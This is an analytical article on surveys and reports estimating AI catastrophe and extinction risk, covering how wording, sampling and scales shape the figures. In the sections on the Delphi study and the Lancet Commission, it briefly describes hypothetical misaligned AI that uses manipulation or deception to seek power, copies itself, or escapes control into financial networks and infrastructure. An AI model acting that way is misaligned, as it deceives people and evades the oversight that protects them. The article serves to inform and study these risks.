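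According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the survey's organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after excluding those from people they had invited by mistake.

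The question journalists quote most often is about the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It doesn't mention AGI and, like Carlsmith's definition of an existential catastrophe, it covers more than extinction. In the 2024 survey, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

The organisers also asked two variants of this question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports the answers to all three versions from the survey's earlier editions.

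| Cause and period in the question | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 14.4% | 5% |

Across all three versions in 2024, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. A minority's very high answers pull up the mean, so a newspaper that reports 18% is giving a higher number than most respondents chose. But the median of 10% doesn't show how many of them were far more worried.

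The median answer to the main question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, but the doubling exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median a long way. For example, if 51 out of 100 people answer 5% and 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but if two people switch from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

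The share of respondents who gave 10% or more also depended on the wording of the question. In 2023 it ranged from about 38% to 51% across three versions. The 2024 figure of 51% combines all three, so it shows a large increase in concern when compared with the lowest 2023 figure and none when compared with the highest.

The typical AI specialist in the tournament was not very far from the typical published researcher in the AI Impacts survey, although the survey's answers seem far more pessimistic. The questions differed. The tournament's AI specialists gave a 3% chance that the human population would fall below 5,000 by 2100. The AI Impacts respondents could include permanent loss of power, and most were given no deadline. The closest match is the version of the survey question with a 100-year limit, which had a median answer of 5% in 2023.

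In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from machines that surpass people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. These views are consistent, since an outcome can be likely to be good and still carry some risk of disaster. Researchers were divided when the organisers asked in 2024 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future. A faster pace was chosen by 34%, a slower one by 34% and the current one by 29%.

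AI Impacts does not ask for the probability of nuclear war or a pandemic, so its surveys provide no basis for ranking AI against either. The 10% is also not directly comparable with the tournament's 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war, because the two figures are different people's estimates of different outcomes over different periods.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts also asks in two ways when machines will overtake human workers. It asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It asks others about full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what would be possible, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't affect the answers.

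The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A job is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every job too. Yet respondents put the date for occupations more than half a century after the date for tasks. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large.

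One possible reason the question about occupations gets a later date is that it makes people think about particular jobs. Respondents to that question considered examples such as truck driver and surgeon, then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may see obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. This could make the later date more carefully considered. But respondents may also be imagining patients who refuse a robot surgeon, and the question wasn't supposed to include such refusals.

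The forecast for tasks fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024, with the largest drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. The date for occupations also moved closer, so the trend appears with either wording, though the dates are far apart. A journalist could truthfully report from the 2024 survey that AI researchers expect machines to match people at every task by 2042, or that they don't expect machines to be able to do every job until almost 2100.

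Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer requested. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents name the year by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it will be reached within 10, 20 or 50 years. Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both, but the fixed-years framing has tended to produce later dates. The organisers combine the results, so the published median is partly a compromise between the two framings.

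AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reducing the forecasts to a single date. A range of dates is harder to quote, but it is much more faithful to what respondents know. The paper combines the 2023 answers on tasks and occupations and finds a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The questions about extinction have a similar inconsistency. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by advances in AI, so the question about loss of control should produce a lower probability than the question about AI advances in general. It produced a higher one in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two versions, but the 2023 samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap of about three percentage points. A specific story is often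 easier to imagine than a general category, and people may mistake that ease for likelihood.

The 100-year limit, by contrast, lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. Either respondents think nearly all the danger will come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in an experiment on members of the public. It asked some of them for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds in the form "1 in X". The estimates given as odds were about a million times lower, enough to turn a 5% chance into one in 20 million.

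People who answer in percentages may feel that they should choose a whole number between 1 and 99, so even someone who thinks the danger is negligible might write 1%. Asking for odds may push answers lower, since "1 in X" suggests that X should be large. Neither format reliably shows what people believe, since most of them have probably never needed to decide whether the chance of extinction is one in a hundred or one in a million.

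The experiment doesn't show that experts' estimates would be just as unstable. Superforecasters in the tournament were willing to use very small percentages, and gave 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030. The estimates from published AI researchers are more worrying, because their medians of 5% and 10% are round numbers that a person might pick to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". The AI Impacts results don't show how many researchers would give a hundredth of those figures if asked for odds.

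### Who answers

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not take part. If they were less worried on average than those who did, the published mean of 18% is too high. For example, if they would have answered 5% on average, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 6%. But people who think the subject is hopeless may also ignore surveys about it, in which case the published mean could be too low.

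The organisers checked for this kind of bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias from differences in, say, seniority or region less likely, but the organisers could not check whether the people who didn't respond had different views about extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could make the predicted dates for AGI too early, and it might bias the estimates of risk in either direction, because an enthusiast may expect AI to cure diseases, to become powerful enough to escape control, or both.

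The sample also misses many of the people who build the most advanced systems. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and the leading companies have published less at these conferences in recent years, so the organisers think those companies' employees are probably underrepresented. These employees know things about unreleased systems that academics don't, but they also have financial reasons to believe that their work is important and that they can do it safely.

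The nonprofit Palisade Research recorded video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, and it admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but they provide almost no evidence of how many share that worry.

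*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a public event on existential risk from AI at Harvard University. Before the event began, they answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was in the range from 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. Self-selection may explain part of the gap, since the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject. But the adapted question also added the word "unimpeded", respondents chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years of progress in AI separated the two surveys. These differences make the two groups' answers hard to compare, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of self-selection.

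Selection also affected the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, a movement in which extinction from AI has long been a major concern, compared with about 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups might therefore reflect their social ties. People may also join such a movement because its arguments persuaded them, so these ties don't show that the experts are wrong. But 80 people with so many connections to one another provide less independent evidence than 80 unconnected people would.

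*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about safety may make researchers worry more, or those who already worry may be more likely to read about it, while those who find the idea silly ignore it. Only about a fifth of those surveyed had heard of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, so many highly skilled researchers are evidently giving opinions on a danger without knowing one of the main reasons for believing in it.

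### What could count as expertise

AI researchers know how systems learn and where they tend to fail, which helps them judge whether developers could build AGI and perhaps whether developers could control it. But the probability of extinction also depends on how governments would respond to early accidents, how well armies protect their weapons and how much of the economy people hand over to machines. Publishing a conference paper on image recognition does not qualify someone to judge these factors. Nuclear strategists and historians may know more about some of them, but may not understand what the systems could do.

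Superforecasters, by contrast, have shown that they can weigh scattered evidence and avoid overconfidence, mostly on questions about the next year or so. No one knows whether this skill carries over to the next 78 years. Even their advantage over experts is disputed. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter points out that the main study behind the claim combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods. When both groups used prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, they did about equally well. The tournament's short-term questions don't settle the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

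Experience could in principle show whose estimates of extreme danger are better, but it would take an impossible number of cases. Suppose a hundred separate dangers all resembled AI. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were right for each, there would be about a 68% chance that none of them caused extinction. If the AI specialists' 3% were right, the chance would be about 5%. A hundred such dangers passing harmlessly would therefore be fairly strong evidence for the superforecasters, but one passing harmlessly would be almost no evidence for either group, because both gave that outcome a probability of at least 97%.

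Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recognised this problem before the tournament began. They argued that ordinary forecasting contests suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and early events that reliably indicate later ones are hard to find. They proposed also measuring other abilities, including how well people predict other forecasters' judgements. That measure can identify someone who doesn't know what the other side believes, but not a group that understands everyone's views and is wrong about the future. It also gives no extra credit to a lone dissenter who turns out to be right.

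## Which dangers of AI experts rank highest

Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 3% may fear a system that escapes control or a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen, and the estimate alone doesn't show which. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to rate 24 dangers of AI separately. AGI is not on the list. The study, published in June 2026, covers the five years to 2030, and its core researchers work at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in Australia.

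### The panel and the scale

The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Some came from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, colleagues suggested others, and the rest nominated themselves on a public form. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people from the database or at a colleague's suggestion, and 163 (20%) of them completed the survey.

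Most people on this panel study the dangers of AI, while the AI Impacts surveys went to published AI researchers whether or not they did. The panelists know more about the subject, but Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that experts may worry most about the risks they specialize in. Only nine panelists said they worked for a leading AI company.

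This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing what others think. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw charts of the panel's ratings and read one another's comments and AI-written summaries of them. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ended before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026.

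For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including damage to the environment, privacy and democracy. The table shows the definitions for two of the ten.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
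| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against the risks of AI. In the other, they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify these measures, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a strict licensing law.

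### The results

Under business as usual, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigation, five risks were still above 10%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by misaligned AI (AI that pursues its own goals).

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation |
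|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misaligned AI | 3.44 or lower | About 17% | 9% |

Saeri and colleagues report that mitigation would lower the figure for misaligned AI by eight percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual.

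The panel ranked the risks differently by average severity than by chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics, a race in which developers release unsafe systems, tied for first on severity, but the panel thought it less likely than power centralization to end in catastrophe. False information ranked fifth on severity, even though the panel thought misaligned AI more likely to be catastrophic.

For example, suppose experts give one risk a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome, 30% of a severe one, 30% of a substantial one and 20% of a minor one. They give another risk 10%, 50%, 20% and 20%, in the same order. Both risks average 3.5, but the first is twice as likely to be catastrophic.

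The average also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the steps at the top are far larger. A certain loss of $5 billion and an even chance of losing either $1 trillion or $50 million both score 4, although the expected loss in the second case is about 100 times higher. For anyone mainly concerned with the worst outcomes, the relevant figure is therefore the chance of catastrophe rather than the average.

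Neither measure shows clearly which risk ranks first. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 15.1% to 27.5% for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks and from 12.1% to 24.8% for one from power centralization. Different people also rated each risk, because experts answered only for subjects they said they knew. Weapons and cyberattacks had 84 such experts, power centralization had 80 and environmental harm had 34. A risk could therefore rank higher simply because the people who study it are more pessimistic, as with the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

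Saeri and colleagues found that the panel also disagreed about severity, with experts differing sharply on how many points a catastrophe deserved. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI and power centralization, than about those with precedents, such as cybercrime.

### Where loss of control stands

The item closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, says such a system might use manipulation or deception to seek power or spread copies of itself. The panel put the chance of this causing a catastrophe at about 17%, compared with about 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for power centralization and 13% for false information. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks includes 17%, so the panel's answers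 are only weak evidence that misuse is the greater danger.

Some of the fear of losing control also falls under other items. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, hacking and copying itself, whether the cause is misuse, goals that conflict with people's, or a malfunction. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate harm by people using AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities reflects fear of misuse and how much fear of losing control. People who expect humans to gradually hand over decisions to machines could also express this under "loss of human agency and autonomy".

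The experts' comments suggest why misaligned AI ranks higher for its chance of catastrophe than for its average severity. Some thought it was unlikely to cause harm but could become catastrophic very quickly if it did. Others thought current systems have no goals of their own and any harm would come from human values built into them. A panel split this way would put many of its points near the two ends of the scale, which gives a fairly high chance of catastrophe but an unremarkable average.

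### How the question changes the order

Environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tie for first place with mitigation, at 12%. Environmental harm isn't among the five most severe risks under business as usual. Inequality and unemployment ties with power centralization at 11% with mitigation, and misaligned AI ranks below all five.

The figure for competitive dynamics drops especially sharply, by more than half, while the figure for power centralization, which starts higher, drops by only about two-fifths. Experts may think that a race between companies is easier to control than a company that has already won. One participant argued that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it, which makes their power hard to reverse by technical means. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that measures may already be under way for some risks,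 and that higher figures have further to fall. The last explanation can't account for the difference here, because the higher figure fell less.

The researchers also showed every expert all 24 risks and asked which three worried them most over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6% with "loss of consensus reality", in which people no longer share a common picture of the world. The gap between first and fourth place was roughly a dozen people. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

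The order can change a lot depending on the measure. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns. Saeri and colleagues think people may have chosen prominent risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

The ranking here also depends on how the list divides the dangers. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are separate items, and an expert could choose both, so between 22.1% and 43.7% of the panel chose at least one of them. A single item combining the two might well have ranked first.

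### What counts as a catastrophe

An outcome counts as catastrophic if it passes the test for any one of the ten kinds of harm. A loss of $100 billion is enough, even if nobody dies, and so is a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. Saeri and colleagues doubt that these outcomes are equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

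The financial test is far easier to pass than the test for deaths. Carlsmith equates a trillion dollars with the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, or about $170 billion each. Katrina would count as a catastrophe on this scale, although it killed fewer than 2,000 people. Covid would pass both tests. A reader who sees only the word "catastrophic" can't tell whether it means a disaster more like Katrina or more like Covid.

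The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after testing the questionnaire on six experts, partly because some of the listed risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

It is also unclear whether a catastrophe has to be a single event. One expert on discrimination doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the losses below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. On that reading, many unfair decisions about jobs and loans could add up to a catastrophe. This may help explain why all 24 risks, including AI that works less well for some groups, still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigation.

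Another expert asked whether to count all the harm AI does or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. If a biased program replaces an equally biased manager, all the harm counts under the first method and none under the second. Experts who answered such questions differently were estimating the probability of different things.

An expert estimating the danger from weapons and cyberattacks could have been thinking entirely of expensive cyberattacks. The 21% for that category is therefore not a 21% chance that AI will help kill a million people, though Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with harm that "could kill millions".

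The low threshold may also make the panel look more pessimistic than it is when compared with other forecasts. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a catastrophe there meant more than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. This is a loose check, because even estimates of 2% and 20% are within a factor of ten of each other.

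The form of the question may also have raised the figures. Someone with no opinion who spread their 100 points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, close to the panel's figure for the top risk. The experts didn't just spread their points evenly, since that would give an average severity of 3 and the leading risks averaged almost 3.5. But people are inclined to give some points to a category labelled "catastrophic" because it is there. The results are more useful for roughly comparing risks within the list than as literal probabilities.

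Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a convenient reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. But they also argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is less exact than it sounds, because engineers in those industries can draw on long records of failures, while the panel's numbers summarise beliefs about events that mostly haven't happened. But Thompson's conclusion doesn't require much precision, since even a tenth of the panel's figures would be alarming for a reactor.

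### Why the probabilities can't be added

The chances of the 18 risks rated at 10% or higher can't simply be added, because they would total at least 180%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But they are not independent. If companies racing one another released a model that helped someone start a plague, the deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and governance failure.

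At the other extreme, if the same few disasters account for the whole list, the chance of any catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for a single risk. The experts did not estimate the overall chance, and the researchers warn against combining their answers into one number.

The study also can't show whether AI is more dangerous than other threats, because the researchers didn't ask about natural pandemics, or about wars and storms in which AI plays no part. Another hurricane like Katrina would count as a catastrophe by the study's definition, and the chance of one by 2030 might be higher than 21.5%. If so, hurricanes would rank above every risk on the list, although hardly anyone thinks they threaten humanity's survival.

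### The Cybernews survey

A smaller and more recent survey asked researchers directly about AGI. Cybernews, a news site that covers computer security, questioned 103 people online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, which researchers circulate before peer review.

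This is a tiny sample of a field in which AI Impacts found almost 20,000 researchers to invite. Each Cybernews respondent counts for about one percentage point, so the decimals in the published results imply much more precision than the survey has.

Cybernews defined AGI for the researchers it surveyed as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

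More than half (54 of the 103, or 52.4%) thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. About 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 people must have held both views. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

In a Cybernews survey, 37.9% of respondents named malicious uses such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons as the main danger of the next ten years, according to *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, an article on the French technology site Alliancy. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, including the concentration of power and economic upheaval. Alignment problems ranked below both. The first two answers differ by about ten people, a gap that chance could easily produce even in a random sample of this size.

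When people can choose only one main danger, their answers also don't show how seriously they take the others. Someone who puts the risk from misuse at 20% and the risk from misaligned AI at 19% would choose misuse. In the same survey, 30.4% of respondents thought it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% thought it not at all plausible. Respondents could have taken "plausible" to mean anything from a 1% chance to a 50% chance, but the answers show that most of them don't consider AI itself harmless. Even so, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected a bad one.

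The Cybernews respondents and the Delphi panel both ranked misuse as the top concern and the concentration of power, or structural effects more broadly, second. One possible reason is that the questions covered only the next five or ten years, which excludes any loss of control that respondents expect later. This explains the Cybernews results less well, because most of its respondents thought AGI was close or already here. At least 33 of the 103 must have held that view and still named misuse or structural effects as the main danger.

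## How a small probability becomes a high rank

Saeri and colleagues compared AI dangers only with one another. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health put AI on the same scale as obesity, smoking and nuclear war. Its 35 members, led by Christopher Murray of the University of Washington and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, launched their report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. They measured threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability.

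The commission put the avoidable harm from "malicious use" of AI at 10.4 billion DALYs by 2100. MixNews' *Ожирение, ядерная война и ИИ* (2026), a story on a Latvian news site, reports that only obesity, low education and income inequality rank higher. Yet the Lancet editorial that Common Dreams quotes calls the likelihood of such a disaster low. AI can still rank high because a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss is a large number.

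### How a threat gets onto the list

When Murray's institute announced the commission, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body weight and drug-resistant infections as threats (IHME, 2022). It left room for others but did not name AI. The commission then went through hundreds of candidates and kept 17.

To qualify, a threat generally has to cause at least one billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100 in the commission's reference scenario, which assumes present trends continue. That is about twice the toll of Covid, which caused about half a billion. Governments must also be able to do something about the threat, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*.

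Accounts differ on whether AI had to meet the same threshold. According to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026), AI and nuclear conflict qualified under a separate criterion, that they could wipe out humanity before 2100. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast page from the Washington think tank, calls malicious AI a "wildcard" but applies the one-billion test to all 17 entries. AI's figure is 10.4 billion, so the difference would matter only if that figure fell below one billion, as it would using some forecasters' probabilities.

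The other 15 threats are obesity, poor mental health, unhealthy ageing, smoking, alcohol, high blood pressure, antimicrobial resistance, natural pandemics, childhood malnutrition, air pollution, climate change, conventional war, income inequality, low educational attainment and the decline of international health aid. Kanem called the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive".

The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too improbable this century. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Dockrill (2026) explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that this was because nobody has made mirror life and it is too early to quantify the danger. Most AI researchers think nobody has built an AGI yet either, but one practical difference is that forecasters had already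 estimated the probability of extinction from AI.

### What "malicious use" includes

The label suggests a criminal or a hostile government. NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* accordingly describes the item as AI that people deliberately use to cause harm, such as to develop biological weapons. The commission's other pathways include autonomous nuclear weapons, and ransomware that shuts down hospitals and banks around the world.

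But the last pathway is loss of control of an unaligned AGI, which is essentially the danger that Omohundro and Bostrom described and doesn't require a malicious person. The commission considers it especially serious if such systems gain access to financial networks, infrastructure or physical tools without anyone's help. Taken literally, the label therefore excludes the one pathway that names AGI. The 10.4 billion also covers ransomware and bioweapons, so it doesn't measure the danger from AGI alone.

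The boundaries between AI and other items are also unclear. The commission lists AI's use of nuclear weapons among the possible causes of nuclear conflict, so a war that began this way could belong to either item. The pandemic item covers only natural outbreaks. A plague engineered with AI's help falls under AI, but one that a terrorist engineers without AI has no obvious place among the 17 items. Dockrill notes that the commission calculated each burden separately and that readers can't add them up, because they would count the same lost years more than once.

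### Measuring the avoidable part

World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the commission's measure as "expected amenable" DALYs, the gap between a threat's harm in a plausible best future and in a plausible worst one. The figures therefore don't forecast how much harm each threat will do. Suppose high blood pressure would cause 30 billion DALYs in the worst future and 25 billion in the best, while another threat would cause 8 billion in the worst and none in the best. The second threat would score 8 billion and blood pressure only 5 billion, although blood pressure would do far more damage in both futures.

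This probably raises AI's rank. The best plausible future presumably has no AI catastrophe, so nearly all of the expected loss counts as avoidable. Climate change, by contrast, scores only 1.89 billion, because its score is the harm from 4.4°C of warming minus the harm that about 1.8°C would do anyway.

The table shows the largest figures. The ranges come from *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare*, a post on the blog of Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo. A blog is a weak source for statistics, but this post's central figures for the first four threats match those in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość. Alarmujący raport „The Lancet”*.

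| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion | 19.5–26.9 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | 12.2–22.8 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | 6.47–28.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion | 0–15.6 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | 0–24.5 billion |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 billion | 6.34–13 billion |
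| Unhealthy ageing | 8.26 billion | 6.38–10.6 billion |

CNN describes AI's figure as about the same as those for natural pandemics and obesity, but the figure for obesity is more than twice AI's. The commission also grouped obesity with poor diet and lack of exercise, which raises its figure. If the other figures were unchanged, AI would rank third with a figure at the top of its range. With one at the bottom, it would fall off the list unless its potential to cause extinction kept it there.

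Those ranges are a good reason for the commission's refusal to call its list a ranking. But the list still ranks the threats, because it shows 23.1 beside 10.4 in the same unit. The commission's members chose a common unit so that people could compare very different threats, and the subtitle of their launch session promised a "framework for prioritizing action".

The figures for AI and nuclear war also differ in kind from the rest. People lose healthy years to obesity every year, and better policy might save roughly 23.1 billion of them. The AI figure is presumably an average over many possible futures, most with no catastrophe and no loss, and a few with losses of hundreds of billions. The worst outcome could therefore be far above the upper limit of 15.6 billion, because ranges of this sort usually leave out the most extreme few per cent of possibilities, including extinction.

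The estimate that preventing nuclear conflict would avoid about 133 million deaths is also an expected loss, so it could reflect either a 4% chance of a war that killed 3.3 billion people or the certainty of one that killed 133 million.

### Rebuilding the AI figure

El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear* explains that the commission turned to expert judgement because there was no AI catastrophe to learn from. In the report, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces both numbers to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The tournament's medians, 0.38% and 3%, match the report's figures after rounding.

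The probabilities were thus four years old when the commission published them, and they predated ChatGPT. They also covered AI in general, with no special attention to malicious use. Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* counts 32 AI experts among the participants, so the 3% is the median answer of at most a few dozen people.

A simple calculation illustrates how such a probability turns into billions of DALYs, though it is much cruder than anything the commission would have used. Suppose that ten billion people are alive throughout the period, slightly more than the peak of 9.5 billion in the commission's own projection, and that extinction, if it comes, is equally likely in any year from 2025 to 2100. On average it would then come 37.5 years before the end of the period, and people would lose 375 billion years of life. Multiplying this by the probability of extinction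 gives the expected loss.

The table does this for several groups whose estimates have already come up, and compares the results with the commission's figures for other threats.

| Whose probability | Probability | Expected loss | Where AI would rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration | 0.12% | 0.45 billion | Below the one-billion bar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.4% | 1.5 billion | Just below climate change |
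| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | 11 billion | Fourth |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, median | 5% | 19 billion | Second |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, mean | 14.4% | 54 billion | First |

Some rows overstate the DALYs lost to AI. The sceptics' figure includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, and the researchers' figures include a permanent loss of human power, which might leave billions of people alive and healthy. DALYs don't measure the loss of power itself. These details don't change the main result, which is that AI can take almost any place on the list. The last two rows summarise the same answers to the same question in different ways.

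Anderson quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade much higher, at more than 10%. On average, an extinction in that decade would come about 69 years before 2100 and eliminate 690 billion years of life. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is 69 billion years, three times the figure for obesity. This is one person's opinion, but the 3% came from so few people that a slightly different panel might have moved AI several places in the ranking.

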